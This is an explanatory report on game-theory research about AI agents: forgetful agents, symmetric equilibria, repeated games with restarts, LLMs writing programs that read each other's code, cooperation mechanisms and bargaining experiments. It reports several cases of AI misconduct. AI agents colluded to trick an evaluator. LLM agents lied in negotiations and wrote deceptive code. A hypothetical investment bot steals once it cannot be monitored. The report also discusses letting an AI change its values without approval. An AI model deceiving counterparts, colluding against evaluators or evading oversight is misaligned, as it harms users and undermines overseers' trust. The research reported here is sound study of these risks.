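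If either player favoured a side, the other could exploit it, so in an equilibrium both would have to choose each side half the time. But the shooter would then contradict herself on half her attempts, for an average payoff of 0. She could average 1 by always shooting left, but then the goalkeeper would always dive left, so no pair of strategies is stable. A shooter who could flip a coin once and remember the result would not have this problem.

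In this game, unlike an ordinary zero-sum game, it matters which player has to reveal its mixed strategy first. The shooter can guarantee herself only 0 if the goalkeeper knows her strategy, but she can get at least 1 if she knows his. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-player zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium exactly when there is no such gap. A designer of forgetful agents therefore cannot assume that a zero-sum game has an equilibrium.

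"Very hard" in the table means complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, whose hardest problems would probably remain difficult even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step. Even deciding whether an approximate equilibrium exists is this hard. By contrast, finding a CDT equilibrium with several players is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues ask whether this makes the one-visit way of reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. Ease of computation alone is a weak reason to prefer it, since a CDT equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal plan.

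### How much is memory worth?

A designer who makes an agent forget, perhaps to protect someone's privacy, may want to know how much this lowers the agent's payoff. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, define the value of recall as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it. Perfect recall restores everything the player once knew but adds no new information. The driver with two exits gets 4 with perfect recall and 4/3 without it, so the value of recall is 3.

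In a one-player game, forgetting can reduce an optimal player's payoff for only two reasons. The player may face the same decision repeatedly without knowing it, or it may forget the result of a chance event. If neither can happen, it can fix all its choices in advance and doesn't need to remember anything.

Both kinds of loss can be large. Suppose an agent has to press a left button five times and then a right button five times, but forgets each press after making it. Its best strategy is to choose at random, which succeeds with probability 1/1,024. With perfect recall it always succeeds, so the value of recall is 1,024. Or suppose an agent sees one of *n* equally likely symbols and has to name it twice, but forgets it after the first time. Its second answer is a guess, so the value of recall is *n*.

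Berker and colleagues derived upper limits on the value of recall from the structure of the game. If chance plays no part, one can multiply each outcome's payoff by the highest probability with which the forgetful player could reach it. The player can achieve the largest of these products, so the value of recall is at most the game's highest payoff divided by that product. The absent-minded driver can reach the second exit with probability at most 1/4, which gives a product of 1, as does never exiting. The limit is therefore 4, compared with the true value of 3.

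These limits are useful because computing the exact value of recall is NP-hard, even with one player. Deciding how best to give an agent a limited amount of extra memory is also NP-hard, even with instant access to the optimal strategy for any game.

With several players, better memory can hurt everyone. In one of the paper's examples, Alice considers letting an investment bot called Bobble manage her money after a free trial. If Bobble cannot tell whether the trial is over, trying to steal will probably get it caught before it has access to any money. So it behaves honestly, and Alice trusts it. With perfect recall, Bobble would behave honestly during the trial and steal afterwards. Alice foresees this and walks away, so both lose the gains from investing. Berker and colleagues proved that perfect recall can reduce both players' payoffs to an arbitrarily small fraction of what they would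 be with imperfect recall.

### Agents in the same position should act alike

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, show that forgetful agents, copies of one agent and players in symmetric positions are closely related. In their example, an AI agent gets 1 for investing a user's money and 3 for stealing it. The user simulates the agent once and gives it no money if the simulation steals. The agent cannot tell which run is real. If it steals with probability *p*, it expects

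(1 − *p*)² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* − 2*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 1/4, where it equals 9/8.

One can also model the two runs as two players on the same team, with chance secretly deciding which of them is simulated. If the players could act differently, one would always invest and the other would always steal. Half the time the investing player would be the one simulated and the theft would succeed, so the team would average 3/2. Two runs of the same program cannot adopt different strategies like this, so the model must require players in the same position to use the same strategy.

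A game symmetry is a relabelling of players and actions that leaves the payoffs unchanged. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails on a coin. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they don't. Swapping the players reverses who wins on a match, and then swapping heads and tails for one player restores the original game. Strategies respect a symmetry if the relabelling leaves them unchanged too. To respect this one, both players must choose each side half the time.

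Symmetry can help select an equilibrium. Suppose two strangers each name a colour. They get 12 each if they match on yellow, blue or green, 10 each if they match on red, and nothing if they differ. This game has 15 equilibria, one for each set of colours the players might randomise over. Yellow, blue and green have the same payoffs, so players without a shared convention have no reason to treat them differently. Only three equilibria give these colours equal probability. In the best of these, both players say red and get 10 each, whereas choosing at random among the other three colours would give them an average of only 4.

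If the same two players meet repeatedly, they can respect the symmetry and still get 12 in the long run. They start by choosing yellow, blue or green at random. After a mismatch, each player keeps its own colour or switches to the other's with equal probability. Once they match, they keep playing that colour.

Respecting symmetry leaves the players worse off if they could have agreed on a colour beforehand, but it can also prevent a disaster. In Chicken, the drivers crash if each aims for its preferred equilibrium, while the symmetric equilibrium makes a crash unlikely. Tewolde and colleagues therefore advise looking at the particular game before requiring symmetry. Some training methods implicitly require it, such as certain forms of self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself.

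Exact symmetry is also easily broken. If matching on yellow, blue and green gave payoffs of 11.9, 12 and 12.1, the three colours would no longer be formally symmetric, but two players slightly unsure of these numbers might still do best to say red. Tewolde and colleagues leave a general theory of such near-symmetries to future work.

Finding a game's symmetries is about as hard as finding those of a network, for which there is no known polynomial-time algorithm. This matters less in practice because a game's designers often know its symmetries from the rules. An algorithm can also find all the symmetries in polynomial time if each player has only a limited number of actions.

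Nash proved in 1951 that every game has an equilibrium that respects all its symmetries. Tewolde and colleagues showed that finding an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries is PPAD-complete, so the requirement does not make the general problem harder in the worst case. It does make the problem harder in team games, where all players get the same payoff, because one can no longer just pick the best cell in the payoff table. Gradient methods are then essentially the best available.

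The most useful results for a designer concern two special cases. If a game has so many symmetries that its actions fall into only a few groups, an algorithm can find a symmetric equilibrium in polynomial time. The same is true of two-player zero-sum games, even if their symmetries are unknown. In these games, the algorithm can choose the equilibrium with the smallest sum of squared probabilities across both players. This equilibrium spreads the probabilities as evenly as possible and respects every symmetry in the game.

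### When players can leave and start again

Forgetting can also happen across a population, when players meet strangers who don't know their past. The folk theorem for repeated games relies on punishing a player who defects, but a player who can find a new partner escapes the punishment. Berker and Conitzer (2024) study this problem in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*. They think it is especially relevant to AI agents such as trading bots, which may find it easier to hide their identity. Their main example has two levels of cooperation.

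| | Defect | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 4, 4 | 11, 0 | 14, 0 |
| **Partial** | 0, 11 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Full** | 0, 14 | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

Patient players with permanent partners can cooperate fully from the start, because a defector would gain 6 once and then lose 4 in every later round. But if players can change partners freely, a player who defects on each new partner can get 14 in every round.

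Berker and Conitzer's solution is to make players worse off when they start a new relationship. All players follow the same sequence of actions with each new partner. If a partner deviates, they leave and start the sequence again with someone else. A harsher punishment within the relationship would not work, because the defector would leave.

Suppose the sequence is Defect, then Partial, then Full forever. A player who follows it gets 4, then 5, then 8 in every later round. A player who defects in the second round gets 11 and has to start again, averaging (4 + 11)/2 = 7.5 per round, less than the 8 from staying. Defecting in a later round gains 6, but the player then loses 4 + 3 = 7 by repeating the first two rounds. Very patient players will therefore follow the sequence. Without the Partial round, they would not, because a player could average 9 by alternating between 4 and 14.

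Starting with two rounds of Defect would also work, but it would lose 8 in payoff instead of 7. The designer has to find the initial period that deters defection with the smallest loss. Berker and Conitzer call this period hazing. They proved that for sufficiently patient players, the best stable sequence is always a finite hazing period followed by the best symmetric outcome forever.

Finding the best hazing period is weakly NP-hard, meaning that it is hard only when the payoffs are very large numbers. The difficulty resembles that of making an exact sum from a given set of coins. Berker and Conitzer give one algorithm that is fast for moderate payoffs and another that gets arbitrarily close to the optimum in polynomial time. Their exact methods also ran quickly in experiments. This is one of the few cases in the lab's work where a designer can usually compute the best equilibrium of a given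 type, as well as prove that a good one exists.

*Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) extends the model to games in which the two players have different roles. Finding the optimal sequence is NP-hard in general, but there is again a fast algorithm for moderate payoffs if the long-run goal maximises the players' total payoff.

The solution still depends on a shared convention. If two groups of agents use different hazing periods, each will treat the other's normal behaviour as a deviation and leave, so members of different groups will never reach full cooperation.

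### Agents that cannot work everything out

All these concepts describe players that cannot gain by changing their behaviour, but a real agent may be unable to tell whether it could gain. Standard theories of rational choice assume that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, including the solution to any planning problem. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) drop this assumption and define rationality for an agent that learns from a long series of different decisions.

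The agent considers hypotheses that recommend choices and promise rewards. To count as rational, it must test every hypothesis that a computer can evaluate efficiently, keep retesting each one from time to time forever, and follow those that keep their promises of high rewards. A hypothesis loses influence if it promises 10 and delivers 2. One that reliably delivers the 5 it promises gains influence unless another reliably delivers more. An agent with limited computing power can meet this standard.

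The theory can be applied to games by treating the other players as part of what the agent learns about. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer proved a folk theorem for the strategies that such agents can converge to when they play each other. The theory's standard gives designers a realistic test of whether an agent learns sensibly, but they cannot use it to predict which of many possible outcomes the agents will learn.

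## Which problems did other groups take up, and what did they find?

Outside researchers have taken up program games more than any of the lab's other problems. Work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) continues mainly at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where the idea began. A few outside researchers have used the lab's papers on simulation and similarity. It is unclear whether anyone outside the lab has used its results on forgetful agents.

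A later paper on one of these problems is weak evidence that the lab influenced other groups, because some of the ideas are older than the lab and some of the people who now develop them have worked with Conitzer or Oesterheld.

### An older line of work on program games

Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004, long before Carnegie Mellon announced the lab. The work of Barasz, Christiano and colleagues on proof-based cooperation came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Critch continued this work there, and later with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. Oesterheld's main addition was cooperation by simulation, which the lab then extended to three or more players.

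Duclaux and colleagues, a group led from ETH Zürich, mostly build on the Berkeley work. They settled a problem that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open, and they took several of their programs from the Berkeley papers. Others came from a 2013 tournament on the internet forum LessWrong in which programs could read each other's code.

The lab's influence is clearer in their work on partial transparency, which the lab's similarity model helped to motivate.

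Some researchers outside the lab study cooperation mainly as a danger, unlike the lab itself. They cite reports from 2026 of AI agents that worked together to trick an evaluator. Some of these agents ended their own runs to get information for others, apparently against their individual interests.

### Language models that write the programs

Program games remained almost entirely theoretical until language models could write code well. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington, was the first study to put language models in these games. It mentions one of the few earlier experiments, in which Hutter trained learning agents that were transparent to each other and found that they did not reach cooperative equilibria. The paper cites the lab's agenda, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner received part of their funding from the Cooperative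 AI Foundation, which also funded the lab.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models can understand a strategy from its code. In each test, a model read one of 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, o4-mini was still right 84.2% of the time, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name.

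Some weaker models needed to reason step by step to be accurate. Mistral Small was right only 40.2% of the time when it answered immediately, but 79.7% when it reasoned first. All the models were less accurate at predicting strategies that involve chance.

A model could score well by always giving the more common answer, so how good these scores are depends on how many of the 239 strategies cooperate. The task is also easier than the one in a program game, because a strategy's reply to an unconditional cooperator is simpler to work out than its reply to a program that reads the strategy's code.

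In the second experiment, two agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code and then played ten rounds of a game. Afterwards, both agents saw the results and each other's code, and wrote new programs. They did this ten times per run, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did ten runs for each pairing.

The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and collect coins of two colours, one for each player. A player gains a point for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses two points when the opponent collects a coin of that colour, so cooperating means leaving the opponent's coins alone.

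Some agents were told only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and a third group to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other types, partly because they wrote defences against the tricks they had seen.

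The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first game. They relied on it much less in later games, because the agents were adapting to their opponent between games instead. Only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, while their Coin Game programs generally became more complicated.

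The cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore looks more like ordinary reciprocity than like program equilibrium, in which programs cooperate in a single meeting because of what they read in each other's code. Reciprocity survived among agents that could have exploited each other's code, which is encouraging, but this is little evidence of whether language models would invent a proof-based program such as FairBot.

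Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types of agent become more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that only maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on the initial mix. They call the results approximate program equilibria. This is generous, because a program equilibrium requires that no player could do better by switching to any other program, and the simulation compared only three sets of instructions given to one model.

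In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), another group working at about the same time also used language models to interpret other agents' programs. They came to the problem from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. They improved the agents' programs step by step using written feedback, rather than relying mainly on prompting. They acknowledged that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had published first and decided not to submit that version of their paper to a conference.

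### Simulation, similarity and memory

There is less evidence about the lab's other work on what agents can know about each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested an additional type of agent inspired by the lab's similarity paper. They also compared one of their deceptive agents' programs to the lab's work on simulation. In the Coin Game, this program listed its possible moves, predicted the opponent's reply to each, and chose the move with the best result. The resemblance is loose because the program assumed that the opponent would take whatever it could, whereas the lab's simulator runs the opponent's actual program.

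The lab has done more work on similarity than any outside group. Kundu and colleagues moved the idea from theory to experiments by testing language models, but their tests aren't evidence that it has spread to other groups.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite the lab's agenda and its work on simulation and similarity, but none of its papers on imperfect recall. One reference list is weak evidence that other groups haven't used those papers. Economists and computer scientists studied forgetful players before the lab did, so others may be using the lab's results in work that has little to do with language models.

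### Which mechanisms make language models cooperate?

The lab has also begun to test cooperation in language models, jointly with Zhijing Jin's group at the University of Toronto. Jin also co-authored the ETH Zürich-led work, so the ETH Zürich group is not entirely separate from the lab. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of changing a game so that selfish agents have a reason to cooperate.

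The researchers used the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a version of the trust game in which both players choose at the same time, and a three-player public goods game in which a player can give up 1 point to give every player, including itself, 0.5. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model was told to maximise its own points, so the experiments tested whether models can find cooperation when it benefits them, rather than whether they are naturally kind.

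They tried four families of mechanism:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see a new partner's recent record. In an extended version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. Everyone knows in advance what the mediator will do, which depends on who has delegated.
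- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments to each other that depend on their actions.

For mediation and contracts, each model first proposed a mediator or contract. The models then voted for all the proposals they approved of and played under the winning one.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can work in theory. If some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. Repetition and reputation both need a high enough chance of another round, and the theorem covers the extended version of reputation. As with the folk theorems, bad equilibria remain, and everyone may still defect in these games.

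The results differed much more than one would expect from the theorem. The table shows average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if all players defect and 1 is the payoff if all fully cooperate. The last column shows the payoffs after a simulation in which the more successful models become more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
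|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the newer models defected nearly every time. Earlier studies had found that models trained to reason cooperate less than others, but here the newer models without reasoning defected too. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated, about half the time, but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

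The Prisoner's Dilemma suggests why mediation and contracts worked better than repetition. In this version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, a player gets 2 by delegating but only 1 by defecting, because the mediator then defects for the other player. If the other player does not delegate, delegating gives the same result as defecting. So whatever a player believes about the other, delegating is never worse than defecting.

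A contract can make the choice even easier. If it requires a player who defects alone to pay the other 2, then cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

Repeating the game gives players no such guarantee. If both players use grim trigger, cooperation is stable when the chance of another round is at least 1/2, well below the 0.8 in the experiment. But a player who cooperates first still loses if the other defects. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, even when they would meet the same players again.

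The models responded to reputation in puzzling ways. They cooperated less when they saw more of their partners' history, and also when another round was more likely, which should have given them more reason to cooperate. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which people tended to give more when help came from someone other than the person they had helped (indirect reciprocity) than when it came from that same person (direct reciprocity).

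The models mostly justified their decisions by their own payoffs and by what would be stable in equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understand why selfish agents might cooperate, but the results for reputation suggest that this understanding is patchy. GPT-4o sometimes recognised its best action and then chose at random anyway, to stay unpredictable. Under contracts, Claude was sometimes too generous and averaged 0.56, while Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14. Scores can exceed 1 because contracts let a model collect payments from others.

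The near-perfect scores in the last column are encouraging but come from a narrow test. The simulation could change only how common each of the six models was. It did not train any model to earn more, and a model trained to exploit the others might behave differently. Tewolde and colleagues also ran each combination of models only three times, so they draw their conclusions from totals across many games rather than from single pairings.

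Mediation and contracts also need more outside help than repetition does, because someone has to run the mediator as promised or enforce the payments. The comparison does not account for how hard this would be, so the best mechanism in the table may be unavailable in a real dispute. All four mechanisms already have close equivalents in human institutions, and the comparison leaves out the lab's more unusual proposals, such as safe Pareto improvements and programs that read or simulate each other.

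### How language models bargain

In these games, the models could usually tell which outcome would be best for the group. Bargaining is harder because each side wants a different deal. *PieArena* (2026) tested bargaining with negotiation exercises from business schools. The researchers started with 326 models and found that the best reached the level of MBA negotiators. They ranked the models and also studied their behavior.

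The researchers present their work as continuing earlier studies of negotiating chatbots, some of which separated choosing a strategy from writing messages. It is unclear whether they drew on the lab's theory, but their main result is relevant to it because Oesterheld has argued that competent agents can still end up in a bad equilibrium. If models already negotiate as well as trained people, greater skill may not remove the remaining causes of conflict.

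*Used Car Salesbots?* (May 2026) examines bargaining in which one side knows more than the other, as a used-car dealer often does. Language models from several families played both sides. Another model with all the information judged how honest the informed side was and how readily the other side believed it.

Informed agents lied systematically, and uninformed agents were slightly too trusting. But lying did not get the informed agents better deals, and the uninformed agents benefited from their ignorance, which is the opposite of what game theory predicts. The models therefore did not behave like the fully rational bargainers in Clifton's account of private information, so that account may be a poor guide to how current models will fail.

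When the researchers rewarded the agents for the value of their deals, the agents became better bargainers and less honest. Training both sides together led to aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller, rather than a compromise near the middle. This fits the lab's warning that choosing a training method also means choosing how to select among equilibria, although reaching a one-sided deal is different from failing to reach a deal. Here too, it is unclear whether the researchers drew on the lab's work.

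### The programme on safe Pareto improvements

The idea of surrogate goals began at the Center on Long-Term Risk. The center now has the largest known programme on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) and uses Oesterheld and Conitzer's formal version of the idea.

Much of the work still involves the same people. The Center lists Sauerberg and Oesterheld's paper on ordinary promises among its own research. Sauerberg, the University of Texas student who used to visit the lab, was also an outside mentor for one of the Center's research fellows in summer 2026.

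In February 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop on how AI companies might make AI systems more likely to use SPIs. According to the Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), outside participants thought it should do more to clarify the concepts and should test models for clearly bad behaviour. The Center used this advice in the research agenda it published in April, which DiGiovanni wrote with significant input from Oesterheld and Sauerberg.

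DiGiovanni expects that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophic conflict would probably use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) without anyone's help, which weakens the case for working on SPIs now. He answers that earlier AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might make commitments that rule SPIs out.

As a precaution, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to ask a human. He argues that this would keep the option open at little risk, though a developer would also have to make sure that an AI could not misuse the exception.

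The agenda proposes testing whether models recommend commitments that rule out SPIs, fail to suggest an SPI when one would clearly help, misunderstand what an SPI is, or are too confident about questions on which experts disagree. The tests would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations in which language models give instructions to other agents. DiGiovanni wants to focus on clear mistakes because trying to change how models bargain in general could have harmful side effects.

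By the summer, the Center had posted a brief update on its first tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. The update gives no figures, so it is unclear how often current models do this. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to run such tests, what to try next, and roughly what should count as a clear mistake. According to the agenda, such mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and results from current models may not apply to later ones.

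The Center's theoretical work also produced a more flexible version of surrogate goals. An agent can keep its general values as long as it responds to threats against the harmless target as if it had changed them. In the earlier example, a very small concession from Alice was enough to get Bob to threaten to make the platinum sphere instead of threatening her life. If Bob is unsure whether she will keep her word, she can offer a larger concession to make up for the risk.

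Under another proposal, two sides bargain as they would have anyway, but accept the result of a simulated war if they fail to agree. DiGiovanni plans to compare such ideas with historical customs. These include single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and counting coup, in which Native American warriors of the Great Plains won honour by touching an enemy in battle.

The Center also hopes to hand some of this research over to AI. In April 2026 DiGiovanni reported his informal impression that models were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, though they helped with some tasks. He thought the range of useful tasks might soon grow quickly. The Center is building a benchmark to find out which tasks it can trust models to do. Some of these tasks involve finding errors in arguments or reproducing unpublished results.

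In its summer update, the Center said that "very limited capacity" was holding back its progress on SPIs. Of the eight fellows it hosted that summer, one worked on SPIs and six on how language models acquire and generalise personality traits. The Center planned to hire for SPI research and announced a four-week online course for August 2026, partly to find and test possible recruits. The course would take five to seven hours a week, with an optional paid project afterwards.

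### Interest from companies and governments

It is unclear whether any AI company has taken up these problems or any government has included them in a research agenda. In April 2026, the Center was still planning to write a case for SPIs aimed at technical staff at AI companies, who it thought might not know the relevant game theory. It wanted to persuade them only to keep the option of SPIs open where that took few resources, not to make expensive changes to training.

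In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues checked three popular leaderboards that companies and their customers use to compare models. They found that only two of the hundreds of benchmarks tracked there involved several agents, and one of these was a set of tests of financial knowledge. A developer that wants its model to rank highly therefore has little reason to make it good at cooperating or bargaining. This is only indirect evidence of what companies work on, since they may still study these abilities internally or for particular products.

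### Why has uptake been uneven?

Once language models could write and read code, a development from outside the lab, researchers could test the old theory of program games with agents that anyone can use. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner say this made experiments possible, and a second group had the same idea within months, which supports their explanation. Program games also interest people who want to prevent cooperation, such as Duclaux and colleagues.

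SPIs are harder to test. To tell whether a change is safe, a researcher has to know how agents would have bargained without it, and a model's answer to one prompt is not enough to establish that. The benefits are also mostly in the future, because the worst conflicts that concern the Center involve AI systems that can make binding commitments in high-stakes negotiations. A company may reasonably give priority to testing for failures that its models already show.

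Despite these obstacles, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues have built surrogate goals into language-model agents, and the Center has started its tests. But nearly everyone involved has a connection to the lab or the Center, so a shortage of trained people is probably another obstacle. Low interest could be a cause of this shortage as well as a result of it. Work on SPIs by researchers whom neither group has trained or funded would be a better sign of wider uptake.
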